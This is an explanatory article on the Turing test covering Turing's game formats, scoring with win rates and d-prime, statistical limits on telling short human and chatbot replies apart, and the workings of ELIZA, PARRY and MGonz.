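# Why low-effort chatbot replies pass as human in Turing-style games, and why short chats are hard to judge

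## Turing's game, its formats and its scores

The Turing test measures whether people can tell a machine from a human by conversation alone. A judge exchanges typed messages with one or two unseen partners, then says who is human. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the test in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. Programmers later entered chatbots in Turing test contests, psychologists ran the test as a controlled experiment, and in 2023 an Israeli company turned it into an online game that drew more than 1.5 million players in a month. Across these settings, replies that are short, evasive, misspelled or rude often pass as human, and people often mistake one another for machines.

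The person who has to decide is the judge (most papers say "interrogator"). The hidden partners, human or machine, are the witnesses.

### The 1950 game and its forecast

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a game played by three people. A man and a woman sit apart from a judge, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out from their typed answers which is the man. The man tries to mislead the judge and the woman tries to help, though her protests do little good because he can type "I am the woman" too. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would decide wrongly as often as before. In the form researchers usually run today, the other player is a human of either sex, and the judge tries to identify the human.

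Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of a right identification after five minutes of questioning. Some later organisers took this to mean that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the percentage and the five minutes were only part of a prediction about the year 2000, and a tester may set both differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that Turing fixed neither a length for the game nor a number of rounds. He wanted a judge with no expert knowledge of machines, which makes the game easier for the machine. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) traces that choice to his quarrel with critics who were sure of human superiority, because they would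 be more embarrassed if an ordinary person could not pick out the machine.

Turing's sample answers include a dodge and a mistake. Asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the witness replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621, which is a hundred too low. Turing did not comment on the error there. Later in the paper he answered the objection that a judge could unmask a machine by its perfect arithmetic, saying that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. He still assumed that the machine's best strategy was to give the answers a person would naturally give, and he declined to go further into the theory of the game. In a 1952 radio discussion he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks". According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the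 Imitation Game*, that would let it escape awkward questions by posing as a foreigner who knows little of the local language and culture.

### One witness or two

The 1950 game is a three-party test in which the judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time and picks the human. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single witness and says whether it is human or machine. Turing compared this format to a viva voce, the oral exam that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it parrot fashion. In the 1952 broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the lone judge with a jury that questions one hidden witness at a time, sometimes a man and sometimes a machine. He noted that jurors who feared the embarrassment of being wrong about a machine might say "machine" every time without proper thought.

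The main reason to prefer a three-party test is that the judge knows the base rate, meaning the share of witnesses who are machines, is one in two. In a two-party test the judge doesn't know it. A judge who assumes that nearly all witnesses are machines will call many people machines, and one who assumes that nearly all are people will judge almost any program to be human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, add that the judge in a three-party test can compare the machine's replies with those of an actual person. In a two-party test the judge can compare them only with their own idea of how people write.

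Comparing two witnesses in a five-minute game leaves less time for each conversation. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the timed versions. The outcome also depends on the human witness, since one who sends bored, three-word replies is much easier for the machine to beat.

### What the scores measure

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. In a two-party test, the pass rate is the share of chats with the machine after which the judge calls it human. In a three-party test, the win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human, so it is 100% minus the accuracy. Many papers use "pass rate" for both, which can lead to invalid comparisons.

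Suppose a judge holds twenty two-party chats, ten with people and ten with a machine, and answers "human" every time. The machine's pass rate is 100%, and the judge's accuracy is 50%, because every answer about a person is right and every answer about the machine is wrong. If fifteen of the chats were with people and five with the machine, the same habit would give an accuracy of 75%, though the judge would still not be distinguishing people from the machine. In a three-party test, the judge can't answer that both are human. This judge has to guess and picks the machine as the human about half the time, so the machine's win rate is about 50%, compared with its 100% pass rate in the two-party chats.

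Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is a measure that strips out such habits. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people make decisions on uncertain evidence. Let H be the share of human witnesses whom the judge calls human, and F the share of machine witnesses whom the judge calls human. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. When H and F are equal, d′ is 0, however high or low both of them are. (At exactly 100% or 0% the formula breaks down, so researchers first nudge such rates slightly inwards.) A separate number, the criterion, records the leaning towards one answer. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why a single success rate cannot replace the pair. In the attention experiments they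 discuss, people may report fewer targets because they notice less or because they have become more reluctant to say yes, and the detection rate looks the same either way.

The table compares the judge who calls everyone human with one who calls everyone a machine and one who has some skill. Each judge has ten chats with people and ten with a machine.

| Judge | People called human | Machines called human (pass rate) | Two-party accuracy | d′ | Expected three-party win rate |
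|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everyone human | 10 of 10 | 100% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Calls everyone a machine | 0 of 10 | 0% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Has some skill | 8 of 10 | 40% | 70% | 1.1 | 22% |

The last figure follows from the standard model, in which the judge forms a noisy impression of each witness and picks the one that seems more human. The judge's chance of being right is the area under the standard normal curve below d′/√2, which is 78% here. The same machine can therefore have a pass rate of 40% and a win rate of 22% with the same judge.

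*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), the white paper on the online game, reports that players guessed right in 68% of two-minute, two-party chats. The company compared this with Turing's forecast of 70%, but his forecast was about a judge who faces both witnesses at once. Players were right about 73% of human partners and 60% of bots, so the bots' pass rate was 40%. The 68% is an average of those two figures, weighted by how often each kind of partner turned up, which implies that roughly six in ten partners were human. A different mix would have changed the 68% without any change in the players or the bots. Pooling all players gives a d′ of roughly 0.9, a modest ability to tell people from bots.

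Researchers have not agreed on a pass mark. Many use 50%, the rate that guessing would produce. Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's wording and used the man-and-woman game as the benchmark, with no time limit and with students and staff of a New Zealand university as participants. Judges found the woman in 16 of 37 games, or 43%, which is not statistically different from 50%, so the two pass marks were equivalent in that sample. Judges found the human in 36 of 37 games against the language model GPT-4-Turbo.

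A 50% win rate could simply mean that the judges were not trying. Jones and Bergen checked for this by including ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges picked ELIZA over the real person in only 23% of games, so they were paying some attention. Guessing also cannot explain rates far above 50%. In the same study, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games while playing a shy young person who uses slang. Judges in those games did perceive a difference between the witnesses, but they usually mistook the model for the person.

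### Why an assistant sounds like an assistant

The machine witness in recent tests is nearly always a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by predicting repeatedly. After this training, it will continue any kind of text, including a teenager's chat log. Developers then train it further to be a helpful assistant, using answers that people wrote for it to imitate or people's choices between its own answers. People judging helpfulness tend to favour answers that are complete, polite and correctly spelled. As a result, a model asked about its weekend is likely to write a tidy paragraph, while a stranger would type a few words.

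*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine answers to questions about short stories in which characters deceive or misunderstand one another. GPT-4's answers were longer than the human ones, had fewer typos and repeated themselves more. With GPT-5, most of the difference in length was gone, but the answers still differed in punctuation and had fewer typos. Chat messages leave less room for such differences than these answers to set questions. Assistants also often say what they are. When *The Turing Deception* (2022) put Turing's sample questions to ChatGPT, it answered the one about chess with "As a language model, I am not capable of playing chess", whereas Turing's imaginary witness had said yes.

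An experimenter can change this style with a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation that the other party normally does not see. A persona prompt is a system prompt that gives the model a character and a writing style. Much of it serves to undo the assistant training. Temtsin and colleagues told their model not to act like an assistant, to keep to two sentences, to make frequent grammatical errors and to leave out needless punctuation. They also asked for formal language, which is odd for a student making small talk and may have helped their judges identify the model. In Jones and Bergen's study, GPT-4.5 won 36% of the time when its prompt only explained the game and told it to convince the judge, about half its win rate with the persona.

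### Low-effort replies, evasion and trolling

A low-effort reply is short and casual, commits to little, and could answer many different questions. For example, "not much lol, u?" could answer a question about the witness's weekend, but it would work just as well after one about work, school or the weather. A one-word reply is not low-effort in this sense if it makes a claim the judge can follow up, such as "Leeds" in answer to a question about where the witness was born.

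An evasive reply avoids the question by changing the subject, asking something back, joking, refusing or insulting. A judge might ask which weighs more, a litre of milk or a litre of oil, and get "why, are you baking something?" Evasive replies can be low-effort, but they can also be wordy and even charming. Turing's witness, asked for a sonnet, evades the request with a full sentence, "I never could write poetry."

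Trolling means provoking, insulting or misleading a partner for fun. Some trolls pose as bots. For example, a human player who is asked for a favourite food might type "As an AI, I do not eat, but I can suggest recipes." Jannai and colleagues found that many players of their game posed as bots. Turing's rules leave little room for trolling, because the human witness is supposed to help the judge. Nobody enforces that in an open online game, so mistaking such a player for a machine is weak evidence about the judge's skill.

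### Telling a machine apart and calling it intelligent

Whether a machine is intelligent is a different question from whether a judge can tell it from a person, but arguments about the test often confuse the two. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with the game. He treated success as enough to show thinking, though an intelligent machine might still play badly. He reasoned that we credit other people with thought because of how they talk and behave, so we should hold a machine to no higher standard. The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that talks sensibly but understands nothing, because it merely looks up each reply in a gigantic table of stored conversations. Turing and his colleague Max Newman had considered a similar machine in 1952 and replied that its search might take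 thousands of millions of years. That rules the machine out as a practical contestant, but Block needed it only to be conceivable. The disagreement is about whether good conversation is evidence of thought or whether the inner process matters in its own right.

Researchers can count how often judges go wrong without settling any of this. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) calls this second question potentially the more urgent, since it bears on whether people know what they are talking to. Jones and Bergen regard their test as a measure of humanlikeness, or more exactly of how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human and avoids the judge's idea of a machine. When a crude chatbot passes, the usual explanation is the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a simple program with understanding it does not have. But many of the judges who chose ELIZA said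 it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. They chose it because it did not match their idea of a machine as polite and knowledgeable, not because they saw a mind in it.

Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks of style cannot explain a win in a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person. That argument depends on how much the person reveals. Their five-minute games had a median length of eight messages, and most judges spent them on small talk. If the human witness offers nothing beyond "im good, bit tired", a machine that writes the same way matches them fully, and neither gives the judge any sign of intelligence.

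## How much a short exchange can reveal

A person and a machine rarely write in exactly the same way, but in a short chat the judge sees only a small sample of what each might have written. Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how often the best possible judge would be right given such a sample. Actual judges can fail because the text holds too little information about its source or because they make poor use of that information, and the limit helps separate the two. Zhao and colleagues call the information in the text "encoding" and the amount the judge extracts "readout". An accuracy of 50% could come from a failure of either.

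### The best possible judge

Suppose a judge asks "what did you do this weekend?" and gets one reply from a partner who is equally likely to be a person or a bot. Suppose also that the judge knows exactly how often people and this bot send each kind of reply, which no real judge does. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Reply | People send it | The bot sends it | Gap | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
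| "idk lol" | 8% | 6% | 2 points | human |
| "not much, u?" | 30% | 30% | 0 points | either |
| A specific answer with a typo | 40% | 24% | 16 points | human |
| A specific answer, neatly typed | 22% | 40% | 18 points | machine |

The judge does best by naming whichever source sends a given reply more often. A judge who answers "machine" to the neat reply and "human" to everything else correctly identifies 78% of people and 40% of bots, or 59% on average.

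Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two columns are. Let p(x) be the probability that a person sends reply x, and q(x) the probability that the bot does. Then

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where the sum runs over every possible reply. TV is 0 when people and the bot send the same replies equally often, and 1 when they have no reply in common. The gaps in the table add up to 36 points, so TV is 0.18. At even odds, the judge's chance of seeing reply x and being right about it is half the larger of p(x) and q(x). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, so adding up over all replies gives

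best accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2,

which is 59% again. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the same limit from the other side, as a smallest possible error of ½(1 − TV). He stresses that the overlap belongs to the evidence, so better software cannot remove it. The formula also covers a whole conversation if x stands for the complete transcript.

The two low-effort replies make up 38% of what people send in this example, but they contribute only 1 of the 18 points of TV. A bot gains by sending them only if it does so about as often as people do. If this bot sent only low-effort replies, TV would be at least 0.62, because 62% of the human replies are specific, and a judge who knew these proportions would be right at least 81% of the time. Such a bot is easy to catch in principle, and it passes only if judges do not know how often people send low-effort replies.

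### What one "idk lol" is worth

To update a judge's odds that the other player is human, Bayes' rule multiplies them by the probability that a person would send the reply, divided by the probability that the bot would. People send "idk lol" 8% of the time and the bot 6%, a ratio of 4 to 3. A judge who began at even odds should now put the probability of a human at 57%. The reply sounds human, and people send it more often than the bot does, but the judge has learnt very little from it.

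The judge's belief depends on the ratio between how often humans and bots send a reply, not on how rare the reply is. If the bot sent "idk lol" just 0.5% of the time, the ratio would be 16 to 1 and the judge's belief that the sender is human would rise to 94%. That is roughly right for a chatbot in its ordinary, helpful style, which would hardly ever write that. A persona prompt raises the rate to 6% without the judge knowing. The judge then reasons correctly from an outdated figure and reaches 94%, when the evidence supports only 57%. This is probably a large part of why low-effort replies pass as human.

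It is just as hard to be certain that a text came from a machine. Schnell points out that a judge who starts with any doubt can be sure only if no human could have produced the text. Even "As an AI, I do not eat" could come from a human in a game where players pose as bots.

### How replies add up

Weak evidence accumulates. Suppose each reply gives the judge a noisy impression of how human the witness is, with a d′ of 0.2. If the judge adds up the impressions from n independent replies, the difference between human and machine grows n times, while the noise grows only √n times, because random errors partly cancel. The sensitivity after n replies is therefore

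d′ = 0.2 × √n.

Three-party accuracy is, as before, the area under the standard normal curve below d′/√2. In a two-party test where the other party is equally likely to be a human or a machine, the best possible accuracy is the area below d′/2. The last column of the table does not assume independence.

| Replies | d′ | Two-party accuracy | Three-party accuracy | Three-party accuracy, replies correlated at 0.1 |
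|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 54% | 56% | 56% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 58% | 61% | 60% |
| 11 | 0.66 | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| 100 | 2.00 | 84% | 92% | 67% |

The witness sends about four replies in one of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. At the same pace, it would send about a dozen in a fifteen-minute game, a length that researchers have also tried. In this model, tripling the length of the game raises a competent judge's accuracy by only about seven points. Small differences also take many replies to detect, because the judge's total d′ grows with the square root of the number of replies. If a better persona prompt halves the d′ of each reply, the judge needs four times as many replies to do equally well.

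Detection software follows the same general pattern. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) reports that every detector tested did worse as researchers shortened essays in steps from about 300 words to 50, always cutting at the end of a sentence. Chat messages are often even shorter, at under ten words.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that replies are independent. A person who types "idk lol" once is likely to type it again, and so is a bot prompted to play a curt persona. If the replies were independent, four such replies in a row would raise the judge's estimated probability that the other player is human from 50% to 76%. But the second, third and fourth probably add almost nothing, because a curt person and a curt bot would both have sent them.

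The general version of the problem is that people differ from one another. Some are chatty and some are terse, and a witness who seems unusually machine-like in one reply tends to seem so in the next. If the correlation between any two replies from the same witness is r, then

d′ = 0.2 × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r)).

With r at 0.1, a hundred replies give an accuracy of 67% instead of 92%, and more text would barely raise it. By then the judge knows precisely how terse the witness is, but still not whether it is a person or a bot.

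Judges can also learn from comparing replies. If a witness claims to have grown up in Leeds and ten minutes later says it was Texas, the contradiction is evidence that neither reply provides alone. Adding up separate impressions of each reply misses this. Low-effort witnesses rarely give judges such evidence because they make few claims that a later reply could contradict.

### A judge who reads the clues backwards

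More text helps only if the judge interprets the clues correctly. Suppose a judge believes that typos mean a human, but the bot has instructions to make typos and makes more of them than people do. Every extra message gives the judge another reason to choose the bot as the human. If each reply carries a d′ of −0.2 for this judge, accuracy in a three-party test is 39% after 4 replies and 8% after 100. The judge also becomes more confident, and nothing in the game will correct the mistake unless someone reveals the answers.

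Zhao and colleagues measure this with an alignment index that runs from −1 to 1. They estimate how strongly each feature of the text, such as length or punctuation, points to a human or a machine, and how strongly the judge's choices depend on it. The index is 1 when the two sets of weights are in proportion, near 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when the judge's weights are exactly reversed. In the simplest model, with independent and equally noisy clues, the judge's d′ is the best possible d′ multiplied by this index. If the best possible d′ after a hundred replies is 2, a judge with an index of 0.5 would be right 76% of the time, and a judge with an index of 0 would still be guessing. Language models can have the same problem. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick out the human answer, it tended to choose the longer one, although the longer answers mostly came from GPT-4.

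GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% against Jones and Bergen's judges corresponds to a d′ of about −0.9, so an onlooker who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The transcripts therefore contained information about which witness was the machine. A win rate of 50% is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the witnesses wrote alike, that the judges missed the differences, or that some judges read the differences correctly and others drew the opposite conclusion.

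### What trolls do to the limit

Trolling can lower the limit itself. Suppose a share e of the human players write exactly as the bot does. The mixture of all human players then sends reply x with probability (1 − e)p(x) + e·q(x). Subtracting q(x) leaves (1 − e)(p(x) − q(x)), so every gap shrinks by the same factor and

new TV = (1 − e) × old TV.

If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.5 without trolls, and 30% of the humans are trolls of this kind, TV falls to 0.35 and the best possible accuracy in a two-party test falls from 75% to 67.5%.

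Longer conversations do not solve this. TV can't exceed 1, so with 30% trolls it can't exceed 0.7, and the best accuracy can't exceed 85%. The remaining 15% of judgments are errors about trolls, who make up 30% of the human half of the partners. In a three-party test, the judge has to guess whenever the human witness is a troll, so accuracy after a hundred replies falls from 92% to 79%.

Few trolls can imitate a particular bot exactly. They are more likely to imitate a popular idea of how bots write, with stiff grammar and offers of further help. If the bots in the game never write like that, such a message is strong evidence of a human, which makes the task easier for the best possible judge. An ordinary judge who shares the popular idea will call these trolls machines, even though the text contains plenty of information that could identify them as human. Players who posed as bots in the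 online game that Jannai and colleagues describe were probably closer to this kind of troll.

### Two bounds that seem to disagree

In 2023, two groups at the University of Maryland published theorems about detecting machine text that appeared to reach opposite conclusions. Both used the AUROC, a common measure of detector performance. A detector gives each text a number for how machine-like it looks, and the AUROC is the probability that a random machine text gets a higher number than a random human one. It equals the accuracy of a judge in a three-party test who scores each witness the same way and picks the less machine-like one as the human, so 50% is chance.

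Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that no detector can exceed

AUROC = ½ + TV − TV²/2.

The proof starts from the fact that the share of machine texts a detector catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. The bound is about 60% at a TV of 0.1 and 68% at 0.2. A detector that catches 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human texts needs a TV of at least 0.89, so the two kinds of text can hardly overlap.

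They then argued that detection would become harder as language models improved, because a better imitator of human text has a smaller TV. That step is an assumption, and they had limited evidence for it. Nobody can calculate TV directly for real text, because there are too many possible passages. They calculated it exactly for small neural networks trained on artificial sequences. They estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by sorting its vocabulary into five groups and comparing only the sequences of groups. In both cases, TV fell as the models grew. Grouping words can hide differences but can't create them, so the estimates may be far too low. These models also had no assistant training, and how far a persona prompt undoes that training may matter more to a judge than model size.

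Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that detection is possible whenever TV is above zero, provided the detector has enough samples. Their proof can be followed with an example. If TV is 0.1, there is some set of replies that the bot sends 10 percentage points more often than people do, say 60% against 50%. Count how many of n independent replies fall in the set and draw the line halfway, at 55%. The chance that a person ends up above the line, or the bot below it, is at most exp(−n × TV²/2) in each case. For an accuracy of 95%, about 600 replies are always enough. The number needed grows with 1/TV², which is the square-root rule again. (They state the theorem with a symbol that usually marks a number one can't do without, but the proof gives a number that suffices.)

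Some kinds of difference between human and bot can be detected in far fewer replies. In the bell-curve model behind the table of accuracies, where slight differences such as tone have to add up, a TV of 0.1 per reply requires about 170 replies for 95% accuracy. If the TV is still 0.1, but because a tenth of human replies contain something the bot can never produce and the rest are just like the bot's, 22 replies are enough, since a single reply of that kind shows that the writer is human.

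Chakraborty and colleagues also ran tests on news articles and encyclopedia passages. A simple classifier that counts words had an AUROC of 73% with one passage and 97% with two from the same source. The theory predicts a smaller rise, to about 81%, if the two passages are independent and equally informative. The difference may come from building many pairs out of a fixed pool, which puts the same passage in several pairs. The AUROC still rises with more text, as the theorem predicts.

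The theorems are consistent. The TV in Sadasivan and colleagues' bound is for whatever text the detector sees, and Chakraborty and colleagues use the same formula with the TV of n samples taken together. If the TV is 0.1 for one short message, it is at least 0.9 for six hundred independent messages. Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind a suspicious Twitter account, which may have hundreds of posts. A judge in a five-minute game has about four replies and can't get more, so the pessimistic result applies. The same bot could be nearly impossible to identify in the game but easy to identify from a year of its posts.

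Chakraborty and colleagues' guarantee also weakens when replies depend on one another. They extended the theorem to text divided into separate topics, with dependence inside each topic, and found that the number of samples needed rises with the strength of the dependence and the size of the topics. If the whole conversation is one topic, the number of extra samples needed grows as fast as the conversation. Their proof then gives no guarantee unless the dependence is weaker than about half the TV, a condition that chats with one curt witness may well not meet.

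### What later work has added

Both 2023 theorems treat human writing as one known source. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, objects that a university marking an essay has no such source, because each student writes differently and the marker doesn't know how a given student writes. If 10% of students write within a TV of 0.05 of the machine, a detector that catches 80% of machine essays must wrongly flag at least 7.5% of all students who wrote their own. If instead no student may face more than a 1% risk of a false accusation, and the student nearest to the machine is at a TV of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays. Garland presents these numbers as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real overlap.

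Garland's argument also applies to strangers in a chat, whose style the judge doesn't know either. If a troll writes exactly like the bot, the total variation distance between them is zero, so a judge who must not accuse more than 1% of such players can catch no more than 1% of the bots. If the nearest human differs a little from the machine, longer text can still separate them. Garland's limit applies to a single submission, and he recommends collecting more evidence, such as drafts, earlier work and an oral defence.

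Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, found the exact boundary between cases where more text helps detection and cases where it doesn't. They consider the reverse of trolling, where each word of the machine's text has probability ε of coming from another source, which can be chosen to make detection as hard as possible. If the machine is never more than twice as likely as some human writer to choose any given next word, whatever came before, then replacing half of the words can make the machine's text statistically identical to that writer's, and no length of text will reveal the difference. In general, the boundary is at ε = 1 − 1/R, where R is the largest such ratio for the human writer closest to the machine by this measure. When ε is below this boundary, a suitable test's chances of mistaking a person for the machine and the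 machine for a person both approach zero as the text gets longer. The result assumes that the choice of each word depends on a limited stretch of preceding text, and that people and the machine can use the same words in the same places.

In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) found that detectors could again distinguish machine text rewritten to pass as human in a single document when they had several documents from the same source.

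Schnell adds that a judge in a conversation, unlike a detector given a finished essay, can choose the questions. The judge can ask whatever is most likely to make a person and a machine respond differently, then use the answer to choose the next question. In his notation, each questioning strategy has its own TV, and the best judge uses the strategy with the largest TV. The option to adapt can never make the best possible test worse, because the judge can always ignore the answers and follow a fixed list of questions.

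Evasive replies take away the judge's advantage of choosing the questions. If the witness answers "idk lol" to a riddle, a sum and a question about last night's football, the choice of question made no difference to the reply. Whether the evasion is itself a clue depends on how often people dodge questions too. If people dodged 10% of pointed questions and the bot dodged 60%, each dodge would multiply the odds of a machine by six, and two dodges would take a judge from even odds to 97% (if the dodges were independent). If strangers with no reason to cooperate dodge nearly as often as the bot, the judge learns almost nothing from the question or the refusal to answer it.

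## Early programs that passed by evasion, insult and silence

A dodged question points to a machine only if people in the witness's position would have answered it. Early chatbot developers exploited this by giving their programs roles in which a person would dodge too, such as a therapist who turns questions back on the asker or a paranoid patient who distrusts whoever is asking. A judge who accepts the role compares the program with human therapists or patients, so its evasions look normal. Most of these programs only matched words in a message against lists and printed a prepared reply.

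### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. People typed to it on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and it typed back. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program worked so that readers would stop marvelling at it and think "I could have written that".

The rules are in a script, a file separate from the program. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients to keep talking by restating what they say. In a script, each keyword has a rank and patterns for splitting a sentence into parts (decomposition), and each pattern has templates for building a reply (reassembly). In a pattern, 0 stands for any number of words, and a number in a template stands for the part of the split sentence in that position.

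In the sample conversation, a woman types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." By the script that Weizenbaum printed with *ELIZA*, the program handles the sentence in five steps:

1. It reads from left to right, finds no keyword before the comma, and throws away "Well,".
2. It recognises "my" as a keyword of rank 2 and changes it to "your". It also changes "me" to "you", which leaves "your boyfriend made you come here".
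3. It tries the first pattern for "my", which needs a family word somewhere after "your". The script labels "mother", "father", "wife" and a few others as family, but not "boyfriend", so the pattern fails.
4. It tries the second pattern, (0 YOUR 0), which fits any sentence containing "your". The three parts are an empty one, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here".
5. It takes the first template for that pattern, (YOUR 3), and prints YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

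ELIZA answers the next sentence that fits the same pattern with the next template, which begins "Why do you say your". It repeats a template only after it has used all the others for that pattern.

The word "my" also makes ELIZA build a second reply from the same sentence and store it for later. A dozen messages later, the woman types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA finds no keyword in it, so it prints the stored reply, which asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. This looks like the most perceptive remark in the conversation. If no reply had been stored, ELIZA would have printed something like "Please go on".

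Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it lets one party pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes a later interview in which Weizenbaum compared this to a cocktail party, where people often reply suitably to things they have not really understood.

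Weizenbaum also theorized that the illusion lasts because a speaker makes assumptions about the other party and keeps them as long as the replies can be made to fit. An odd reply may even improve the speaker's opinion of the other party, because the speaker invents a clever reason for it. The speaker gives up the assumptions only when the invented reasons become too many or contradict one another.

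Weizenbaum offered little evidence that ELIZA passed as human. He wrote that some subjects had been very hard to convince that it was not a person, but he didn't say how many or what they had been told beforehand. To test this rigorously, he suggested leading people to believe that a human was typing the replies, then making the program worse until they stopped believing it. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1996), a programmer's account of entering Turing test contests, repeats the most famous story about ELIZA, in which Weizenbaum's secretary demanded to be left alone with it. She knew it was a program, so the story is about her attachment to ELIZA rather than her mistaking it for a person.

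Stories about ELIZA may not all concern the same program. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe getting Weizenbaum's own code running in December 2024, from a printout that had lain unseen in his papers at MIT for about fifty years. That code lacked several features of the published version. During those years, most academics knew ELIZA through a copy written in Lisp, and most home computer users through one in BASIC.

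### PARRY

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built PARRY at Stanford to test the theory that a paranoid person searches every remark for malice before considering anything else. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how PARRY sorts each message as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raises a variable called anger, a threat raises one called fear, and a third, mistrust, rises with the other two. Benevolent or neutral messages lower all three. The program then picks a prewritten reply that suits the topic and the current levels. When anger is high and the other two are moderate, it chooses from a list of hostile counter-attacks, such as "Do you know what you are doing?"

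When PARRY recognises nothing in a message, it asks "What do you mean?", carries on with its own topic or starts a new one. Its failure to understand therefore makes it behave like a patient who suspects a trap. In one transcript, the doctor asks how it likes the hospital, and PARRY answers, "I don't communicate very much with others." Asked why people stare, it replies, "What about my looks?" The real patient in the matching transcript was not very cooperative either. He answered a sympathetic remark by asking what the doctor would do in his place, and he ended the interview abruptly with "Good night".

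In the test, eight psychiatrists each interviewed a paranoid patient and PARRY by typing messages on a teletype, without knowing that one of the two was a program. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the program. Forty-one replied, and 21 of them (51%) were right. Of 67 members of a computing society who answered the same question, 32 (48%) were right.

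These judges compared a human with a machine, as in a three-party test, but they could not ask questions. The interviewers could, but they had no reason to probe for a machine. Colby and Hilf conceded that their program would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews, because its language ability and knowledge were too limited. The sample was also only 41 answers, so psychiatrists' true accuracy could plausibly lie between about 36% and 66%.

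Critics objected that any list of paranoid-sounding sentences would have done as well as PARRY's, however they were chosen. *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1974) reports an experiment that tested this. Psychiatrists rated interviews for disordered thought on a scale from 0 to 9. Real patients averaged 2.99, PARRY 3.78, and a version that picked its canned replies at random 5.94. The paranoid role excused many odd replies, but they still had to bear some relation to the questions.

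Ratings of how well the witness understood language also showed a difference that the choice between two transcripts had not shown, with patients scoring 7.42 and an improved PARRY 5.48. Colby saw little value in asking judges to spot the machine, because nobody had worked out how humans behave over a teletype, and so "almost anything is accepted as being human". He thought PARRY did reasonably well at being paranoid and at being a patient, but failed at being a person because it knew too little.

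### MGonz

Mark Humphrys wrote a rude version of ELIZA in 1987, when he was a computer science student at University College Dublin. In February 1989 he set the program, which he called MGonz, to answer messages sent to his account on BITNET, a network that linked universities, whenever he was logged off. On 2 May 1989 a stranger at Drake University in Iowa messaged the account and argued with the program for nearly an hour and a half. Humphrys (2008), in *How my program passed the Turing Test*, says MGonz had no memory, so each reply depended only on the message just received.

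The source code, which Humphrys published as *MGonz*, is mostly lists. The program first checks for certain opening words. A message that starts with "no" gets "ah go on say yes", and one that starts with "yes" gets "i dont believe it". Nearly all other one-word messages get a complaint that they are too short. For longer messages, the program goes through twenty topics and sentence patterns in random order and uses the first that fits. If nothing fits, it prints one of sixteen stock lines, most of them insults or prying questions.

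Some of MGonz's best replies were accidents. When the student asked, "are there two people on your username?", MGonz asked when he had last had sex. Its list of sexual words included "down there", which it treated as two separate words, so any sentence containing "there" could trigger the subject. Later the student complained that MGonz should type something new, and it replied "paris is a beautiful city", because "new" came from "new york" in its list of holiday words. He took this as a sign of life and remarked that it had said something different.

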